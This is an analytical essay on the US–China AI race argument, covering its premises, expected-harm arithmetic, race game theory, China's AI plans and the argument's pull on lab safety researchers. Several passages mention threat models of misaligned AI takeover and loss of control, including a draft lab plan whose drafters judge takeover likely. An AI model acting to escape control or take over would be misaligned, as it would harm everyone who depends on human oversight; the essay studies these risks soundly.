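# The US–China Race Argument in Frontier AI and Its Influence on Safety Researchers

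## What the race argument is and whom it addresses

The US–China race argument is a case for building advanced artificial intelligence quickly. American AI executives, columnists and officials have made it since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2026 President Donald Trump was making it too. In November of that year, an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But he did not want regulation to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

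The race argument is that the first country to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work will gain a military and economic advantage that others may never overcome, and that China will be that country if the United States is not. On this view, the United States must get there first, and anything that slows American developers, including safety rules, must be worth the risk of losing.

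Some people hold a very strong version of the race argument. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, relies on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, for the claim that a lost lead in AI could be permanent. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more of them. AI is different, on this view, because better AI helps to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), so whoever is behind falls further behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). The position is not limited to Republicans. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI will be behind in everything else, an example collected in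 *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

Others accept the worry about China but draw a milder conclusion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also asks the industry to slow down. So a person can argue for staying ahead of China without arguing for going as fast as possible.

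### The vocabulary

The prize in the race is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke give the common definition of AGI as the point at which AI systems match or outperform people on most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and experts dispute how near it is. US officials in 2026 tend to speak instead of "super intelligence", which strictly means AI well beyond human ability and is further off.

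Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open weights complicate talk of a race because rivals can build on them. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek used Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, to make smaller versions of its R1 model.

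US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. They hold Chinese developers back, whereas most policies that people justify by citing the race would speed up American developers. The Biden administration expanded the controls, reportedly in part to secure a lead in AGI, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke.

The lead here means the number of months by which one country or developer is ahead of another in model capability. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, in remarks carried by The Edge Singapore. In June David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The two ranges overlap only at six months. Part of the trouble is that "ahead" can mean several things, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*,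 asks on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. A country could have the best model and still be slower to use AI in its factories or its army.

Under the race argument, the size of the lead limits how long the United States could delay. Amodei wants "pacing", which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hopes this might give safety research an extra year or two. That is longer than either official's estimate of the lead, so if only American labs delayed and Chinese labs continued at their present speed, the lead would be gone before the delay ended. This is presumably one reason he pairs pacing with export controls and an attempt to reach an agreement with Beijing.

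### Three rivalries under one name

People who speak of "the race" may mean a contest between companies, between countries, or between careful and careless developers. They often shift from one meaning to another within a paragraph.

The contest between companies is the most ordinary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of technology firms racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. This contest doesn't depend on China, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers if every Chinese lab closed.

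The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes the contest between countries as a race for global dominance in which the winner sets the world's standards and collects the economic and military benefits. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think that even this contest combines two kinds of competition. Military competition is about weapons and deterrence, while economic competition is about who sells AI to whom, and being second there is much less frightening. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, plainly had military competition in mind when he ordered AI into a range of weapons and command systems. He said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

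A careful developer in San Francisco may be competing with a careless one in Beijing or in the same city. The case for competing rests on what people in the field call the counterfactual argument: someone will build this technology anyway, so it is better that we build it than someone worse. Amodei gives a version of it. He believes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of whoever builds the technology, and that a careful company can lead others to follow its example by publishing its safety methods and attracting the people they would like to hire. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He also concedes that it works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. So even this theory, which is meant as an alternative to racing, gives a careful lab a reason to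 keep up with the leaders.

All three appear in the opening of Amodei's September essay. He argues that not building AI might simply hand it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic's middle way is to build carefully and succeed commercially. His proposals mostly address the three separately. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check whether that company is being careful. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and would need a way to check that the other side kept to it.

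The distinction matters because these rivalries call for different remedies. A US law that bound every American lab equally would remove much of the commercial pressure to hurry. It would do nothing about competition with China, and might make that competition seem more pressing. Companies opposing domestic regulation therefore have much more to gain from citing China than from citing an American competitor. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observe that AI companies use the race to ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. They conclude that the race to AGI is really between American companies, with the threat of a Chinese AGI as the justification. The lobbying shows that the argument is convenient for the companies, but many of the people making it may sincerely believe it.

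On a Saturday in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, along with Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company, said they would support a coordinated slowdown, which would restrain competition among their companies. The next day Trump objected because of the competition with China, telling reporters that the United States had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. He also suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

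The objection to a slowdown has not ruled out all cooperation. By November, Bessent was describing a dialogue with Beijing in which the two governments would compare model-testing methods and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### The audience inside the labs

The race argument is mostly aimed at voters and legislators. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), a guide to the regulation debate, lists the fear of a Chinese lead as the main argument against new rules. But the people who build AI models hear the argument too, and some have unusual reasons to care whether it is true.

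Safety-motivated staff are lab employees who took their jobs, or stay in them, largely to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Job titles don't reliably identify them, because an engineer who keeps the training computers running may have joined because she thought the lab was the most careful one, while a colleague on the safety team may just enjoy the problems. Motives can't be observed directly, so the label has to rest on what people say about themselves and what they have given up or signed.

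These employees have rare skills that every frontier lab wants, so their choice of employer gives them some influence over the labs. Amodei writes that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that once a few had done so, those companies almost always took more interest in that practice. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because he names neither the practices nor the companies and the story makes his own strategy look good. It is easier to believe that labs compete hard for such people.

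Employees can also see how a company trains a model and what goes wrong along the way, while the public mostly sees what the company publishes. When Amodei wanted outside evaluators who could verify a lab's promises, he chose "employee-like access" as the standard.

Researchers at AI companies get attention when they speak publicly. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*). Many outsiders had said that AI might be catastrophic, but Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed because he had worked with them. Romoser and colleagues report that alarm over AI surged after he quit. The executives endorsed a slowdown within days, though not because of him alone. More than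 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one, and Amodei gives other reasons, including AI's growing role in building its own successors. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley responded by saying that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups hostile to the industry, a telling accusation because much of a witness's value depends on his independence. Coxon said he had acted on his own.

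The usual historical comparison is with the atomic bomb, which many physicists helped build because they feared that Nazi Germany would have one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but almost all the scientists stayed on the project. Joseph Rotblat, who left, is the well-known exception.

### What would count as an effect

Has the race argument made safety-motivated staff more willing to speed up AI development and less willing to criticise it in public?

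Answering yes to either question requires evidence that someone changed their conduct because of China. For the question about speed, the change might be a move from safety research to work that makes models more capable, or a dropped objection to a release. For the question about criticism, it might be a refusal to sign an open letter, or a resignation without a public explanation. The evidence would need to be a record showing that China was the reason, with enough detail to rule out other causes. For example, someone could hurry because an American competitor is about to release a similar model, or keep quiet because the pay is good.

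Belief in the company's mission is the hardest of these to separate from the race argument. At Anthropic the mission, as Amodei states it, already includes keeping authoritarian states from reaching powerful AI first, so an employee who believes in it may have absorbed the race argument too. A rough check is whether the person would have acted the same way if all the rival labs were American, in which case China was not the reason.

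Arbel and Tokson suggest that a race can either put real pressure on labs or give a convenient alibi to those that neglect safety. The same goes for individuals, so a reason someone gives while still deciding is better evidence of the argument's influence than one given afterwards to defend the decision. The argument may also change who works at the labs without changing anyone's mind, because people who accept it apply and people who doubt it go elsewhere. That would be an important effect on the labs, but it would not show that any employee had become more willing to accelerate.

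It is harder to study whether the race argument keeps researchers silent than to study its effect on speed. A researcher who moves to a new team leaves some record, but one who decides against writing a critical essay usually leaves none. She might fear helping China, fear losing her job, or disagree with the critics. A dated message in which she says she held back a criticism because it would help Chinese labs would establish her reason. A chief executive's essay about authoritarian states would not show why any employee stayed silent, even if the whole staff had read it.

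## The argument for racing, premise by premise

A lab researcher who agrees that China is a rival has not yet agreed that her lab should hurry. For that she has to accept several further claims, and speeches about the race usually leave some of them out. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. AGI is near enough that today's decisions will affect who builds it.
2. The country that arrives first will gain lasting dominance over the others.
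3. China will build AGI if the United States does not.
4. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
5. Speeding up American development would change who arrives first.
6. The accidents that speeding up might cause are a smaller danger than the Chinese victory it might prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, find in *Against racing to AGI* that most calls to race rest on roughly the first four premises. Supporters of racing say less about whether going faster would change who wins and how much danger it would add. The case for going faster depends on those claims too, since someone could fear a Chinese lead and still think that American labs are far enough ahead to take their time.

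The claim that AGI is near has become easier to defend. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that forecast timelines have shortened quickly since then, and that AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI.

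Dominance here means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. AGI could do most kinds of work, including research, so the country that controlled it would pull ahead in technology and wealth, and then in weapons. Recursive self-improvement could widen even a short lead.

Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI is in dispute. The case that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one is easier to state, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a strong recent version. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people for surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, and powerful AI might remove that limit. The company adds that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic gains commercially from restrictions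 on Chinese competitors, but the point about repression doesn't depend on its motives.

### When racing pays

A simple inequality brings the premises together. Suppose that China has a chance *a* of arriving first if the United States holds back, and a chance *b* if the United States speeds up. Let *H* be the harm of a Chinese victory, on a scale where a catastrophe such as human extinction counts as 1. Let *R₀* be the chance of catastrophe without racing and *R₁* the chance with it. Racing pays only if

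(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *R₁* − *R₀*

The left side is the harm that racing prevents, and the right side is the danger it adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing cuts China's chance of arriving first from 30% to 20% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. If *H* is 0.4, racing prevents 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 of expected harm but adds 0.05, so it increases the total. If *H* is 0.6, it prevents 0.06 and reduces the total. The break-even value is 0.5, which is the *H* of someone who thinks a guaranteed Chinese victory is as bad as a 50% chance of catastrophe.

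Two people could therefore agree on every probability and disagree about racing only because one of them fears Chinese dominance more. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

*H* has to measure how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, because an American victory could do harm too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a US monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator at home, and anyone who takes that risk seriously should use a lower *H*. Supporters of racing can add the benefits of having AGI sooner, such as earlier cures for diseases. If Chinese labs are more careless than American ones, the extra risk of an accident under a Chinese lead also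 belongs in *H*.

The same test applies to other policies. Export controls could make China less likely to arrive first without giving any American lab a reason to skimp on testing, so they might pass even though general haste fails. (They could also provoke a bigger Chinese effort, which would undo part of the gain.) Someone who accepts the first four premises may therefore have a better case for restricting chips than for hurrying.

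### The lead as a limit on slowing

A country that is ahead can give up part of its lead to gain time for safety work. Suppose it is nine months ahead and wants to keep a three-month lead. It could pause development for six months or continue at half speed for a year. In that year it would make six months' progress while its rival made twelve, so its lead would fall to three months.

The reserve matters because the danger continues after the pause. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft plan for a safety-minded company that is one to 12 months ahead. By default, the company would pause once its AI systems could automate AI research and continuing safety work, and spend most of its lead making those systems trustworthy. It would then hand the work over to the systems, which would need the remaining time to proceed safely. Even so, the plan's drafters think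 takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) compares how much time for safety work different arrangements might provide. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, the US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten years. If those figures are even roughly right, a workable treaty would provide far more time than any lead a company could gain by racing.

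Theft and copying reduce how long the leading country can slow down. If a rival stole a model and cut a nine-month lead to four, a country that wanted to keep three months in reserve could pause for only one month, or work at half speed for two. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close partly by smuggling American chips and renting others in foreign data centres. It says they also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. The company estimates that the American lead is now "at least several months" and could grow to 12 to 24 months if these channels were closed. Stealing a model outright would do damage that is harder to recover from. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only the top level would keep out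 a determined, well-funded state.

Copying has a second effect, which supports slowing down. If Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown would slow China too, while racing would speed up both countries. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* treats an early slowdown in that situation as having almost no downside, and suggests that American labs could go only as fast as China would by default.

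Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of the US lead. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated their cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). The main AI safety bills at the time asked large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the testing at about $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staffing, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits. By his figures, the rules would reduce the US advantage over China in computing power from ten times to the equivalent of about 9.8 times.

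Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. If the true cost is ten times his 1%, a possibility he considers, they would shorten it by about two weeks to a month. Selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about twofold, which on the same assumption would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. The lead in models may well be shorter than he supposed, but even then the rules would reduce it by only days, whereas a deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed in 2026 would use up months.

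### What knowledge of rivals does to risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, links the size of a lead to how careful the winner is. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

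The teams also have some degree of enmity, *e*. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This is nearly the same quantity as *H*. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
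|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, and capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety, whereas a team that knows nothing chooses as if it were average. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and gives up safety to stay in front. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous condition, but when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, it is safer than each team knowing only its own capability (second row of the table).

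In the model, a bigger lead makes the winner safer, which supporters of racing can cite. This favours having a lead, but it doesn't show that hurrying is a good way to get one, because capability in the model is a matter of luck and a team can improve its score only by giving up safety. Halving enmity in the table's first row cuts the risk under full knowledge from 42% to 23%. The model therefore implies that race framing makes an actual disaster more likely if it persuades each country that the other's victory would be disastrous.

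Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and an agreement could let the teams escape the equilibrium. The model also leaves out war, which ignorance of a rival's strength could help to start. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the model that governments should hide their progress from one another.

### Would the first to arrive stay on top?

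Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the premise of dominance for much of their paper and then argue against it. They suggest that a country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that had only today's models, but not one that was slightly behind. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would need a wide lead, and rivals could prevent that by copying its models or sabotaging its data centres.

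The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, by Sam Roggeveen, quotes similar doubts from the writer Dan Wang. Wang expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen replies that being first with the bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. So the value of being first depends partly on whether the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

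Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon thinks that AGI would provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a country with an enormous economic advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

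The strongest answer to all these doubts is recursive self-improvement. If AI improved itself fast enough, the leader might go from one level ahead to 15 levels ahead before a rival could use what it had stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that the faster this happened, the more likely people would be to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. But if dominance is possible rather than certain, *H* is lower, and racing might still be worthwhile if it added little danger.

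### What hurrying does to safety work

Companies often argue that progress in AI helps safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and may eventually be able to use them for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree in part but think that rushing hurts safety research more than it helps. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if the race keeps a lab from stopping.

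A defender could reply that time is more useful later, when thousands of AIs could do in a month research that would take people years. This is why the draft plan for a leading company puts its pause late. But the plan works only if the company then stops, which would be hardest for a company in a close race.

Several dangers would also remain even if AI behaved well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a small group using AGI to seize power, a country attacking to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and competition that gradually moves power from people to machines. Addressing them requires laws, treaties and public debate, all of which are slow. The best reply is that most of these dangers exist anyway if China is racing. Only the difference between *R₁* and *R₀* counts against racing, and a long list of dangers doesn't show that the difference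 is large.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that safety was a reason to race, because if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead that way, since the Trump administration has said it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then impose safety rules on China or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

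Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck contest to push companies to release models before taking sensible precautions, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. That seems right, and it is a good reason to want a comfortable lead, but neither country gains a lead if both speed up equally.

### War and miscalculation

Rendall and colleagues' case against racing rests on three dangers: losing control of AI, the United States starting a race and losing it, and war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side in a crisis might believe that it would win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first, and tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science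 fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that seem harmless.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks faster AI development could make war less likely. In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments misread one another's abilities and intentions. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react. Her argument requires enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the size of computing facilities.

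Kreps makes a fair case for fast and open development, but development in a race would probably be secret, because a country that fears copying has good reason to hide its work. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects speed to make developers cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

### If China would race anyway

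The case against racing is weakest if China will race whatever the United States does. American restraint would then leave most of the danger in place and give up the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what the United States should do in this scenario. They consider the scenario unrealistic because no country is certain to race, and an American race would help persuade Beijing that it had to race too.

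In the example with *H* = 0.6, racing passed because it cut China's chance of arriving first from 30% to 20%. If China sped up in response, its chance might fall only to 28%. Racing would then prevent 0.012 of harm and add at least 0.05.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their whole case as a series of numerical payoffs to one country. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
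|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by doing what the other does, so a country does better to hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. The rise from 3 to 5 depends on the assumption that cooperation is possible and works well, which supporters of racing doubt.

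Advocates of racing have some reason to doubt that an agreement would work. Inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets, and better algorithms could eventually let a country build dangerous AI without a conspicuous data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated substantially, and that the most advanced AI may continue to need large computing sites that are fairly easy to monitor. They are less sure about deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Deterrence might gain time, but it could also lead to missile strikes on data centres.

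Some safety measures need no agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to AI alignment in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

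## What is known about China's aims

The Chinese government and the Chinese companies that build AI models talk about AGI quite differently. The government has published long plans for AI that barely mention AGI, while several company founders say they are trying to build it. People who make the race argument, however, tend to treat China as one competitor with one goal.

### What the plans say about AGI

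Beijing has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and sought a "first-mover advantage", so China's government, too, saw AI as a contest. The benefits it sought were mostly industrial and military, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan set no goal of building AGI. The closest it came was a call for research on combining human and machine intelligence, so that the result might "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

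The next big plan aimed to get people to use AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from crop breeding to elder care. It supported "multi-path" research on models, which suggests that it did not want to rely on a single approach. It also backed very large computing clusters, which any AGI project would need. But the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out.

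China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI at the end of a sentence about other kinds of AI. It calls for China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The plan gives no date, budget or definition for AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, finds that no major national policy document had used the term since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023. Concordia AI considers the wording deliberately cautious.

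Even the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. It can mean AGI in the American sense or simply "general-purpose AI", which can do many kinds of task without being as capable as a person. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how much the phrase mattered. One said it had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than those documents because its priorities usually affect whether provincial leaders are promoted. That is a fair point, but officials who want promotion have much more to gain from adoption, which has numerical targets, than from half a sentence about exploring paths.

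The *15th Five-Year Plan* includes AI in its list of frontier science projects, in an entry covering chips, software, algorithms and data security. It lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" separately, under brain science. According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous weapons. American officials therefore have reason to worry about Chinese military AI whether or not Beijing is seeking AGI.

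China's public plans can't rule out a secret project, but a state project on the scale that American labs think necessary would need an enormous amount of computing power in one place. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to assemble that much.

### Money, chips and the capability gap

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts US technology firms' commitments at over $800 billion a year for 2025–2027 and describes China's AI infrastructure construction as a fraction of that. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading labs, raised about $2 billion in total from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

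Low spending is weak evidence about what the Chinese labs want, because they might spend much more if they had the money and the chips. Beijing's own decisions about chips say more about the government. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. According to Graylin, remarks by the US commerce secretary in spring 2026 suggested that none had yet been sold. A government that believed AGI was close and would settle the balance of power would presumably have bought as many as it could. Beijing seems to have cared more about its domestic chip industry, which Graylin puts one or two generations behind the most advanced Western products. (It might also expect a long race, in which self-sufficiency would matter more than a quick start.)

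The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in spending. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that the model gap had narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three, but he did not explain how it was measured. Bessent's and Sacks's estimates from that spring and early summer ranged from three to nine months. Labs in both countries have released new models since these estimates were made.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. In government tests described in *Virtual Fireside*, the strongest Chinese open model scored about half as high as the leading American model on cybersecurity and failed outright in the most severe category. Chinese models look stronger by usage. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But they cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals, which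 partly explains their use.

Public comparisons also leave out models that the labs have not released. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, and Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. The real gap could therefore be wider or narrower than it appears from the released models.

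### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He does not deny that Chinese and American companies compete, but he rejects the belief that both countries are racing to build the same AI system and that it will give the winner lasting control.

The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, makes the case in detail. Besides the plans and the spending, it cites an article in which China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries benefit from technologies like these by using them widely, and the second country to get electricity was not at the mercy of the first. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AI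 must learn by acting in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, also thinks AGI needs a body.

The evidence from the companies is harder to fit into this account. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Thompson also interviewed Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who said that Moonshot AI had also named AGI as its goal and that other Chinese labs had discussed recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking this so seriously. But Chinese researchers have also been publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help and is close to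 what Americans mean by a path to superintelligence.

These ambitions are probably sincere, at least in DeepSeek's case, since Liang did not expect the public to read his remarks. However, he was speaking to investors, who tend to favor large ambitions. The ambitions show that some Chinese companies want AGI, but not that China is in a national race to get it first. Chorzempa thinks the labs see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies do the hard work on alignment and security and then build on the results. Labs with this strategy would not need to reach AGI first.

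Graylin says that Chinese labs compete with one another far more than they coordinate, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct the labs when it thinks important national interests are at stake, and that it has already pushed some to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

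The race argument doesn't depend on Beijing seeking AGI today, because if a private Chinese lab built AGI, the Communist Party could then take control of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the government's present priorities, but they offer only limited reassurance about what happens if a company succeeds.

### How the framing could make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that the race could become real because Americans act as if it already were. American officials announce a race and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders conclude that they are vulnerable and put more effort into AI, and the Americans then cite that effort as proof they were right.

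Pressure from Washington could lead Beijing to loosen its rules for Chinese AI labs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the Communist Party has repeatedly favoured growth and given AI companies more freedom when it thought China was behind, and tightened ideological control when it felt strong. American pressure can also weaken the people in China who want stricter rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those arguing for safety guardrails in China.

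In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a related problem. Once each government assumes that the other's gain is its own loss, it starts to see even the other's precautions as hostile. On this account, an American proposal for joint safety limits could make the Chinese government more mistrustful, whatever the motive behind it.

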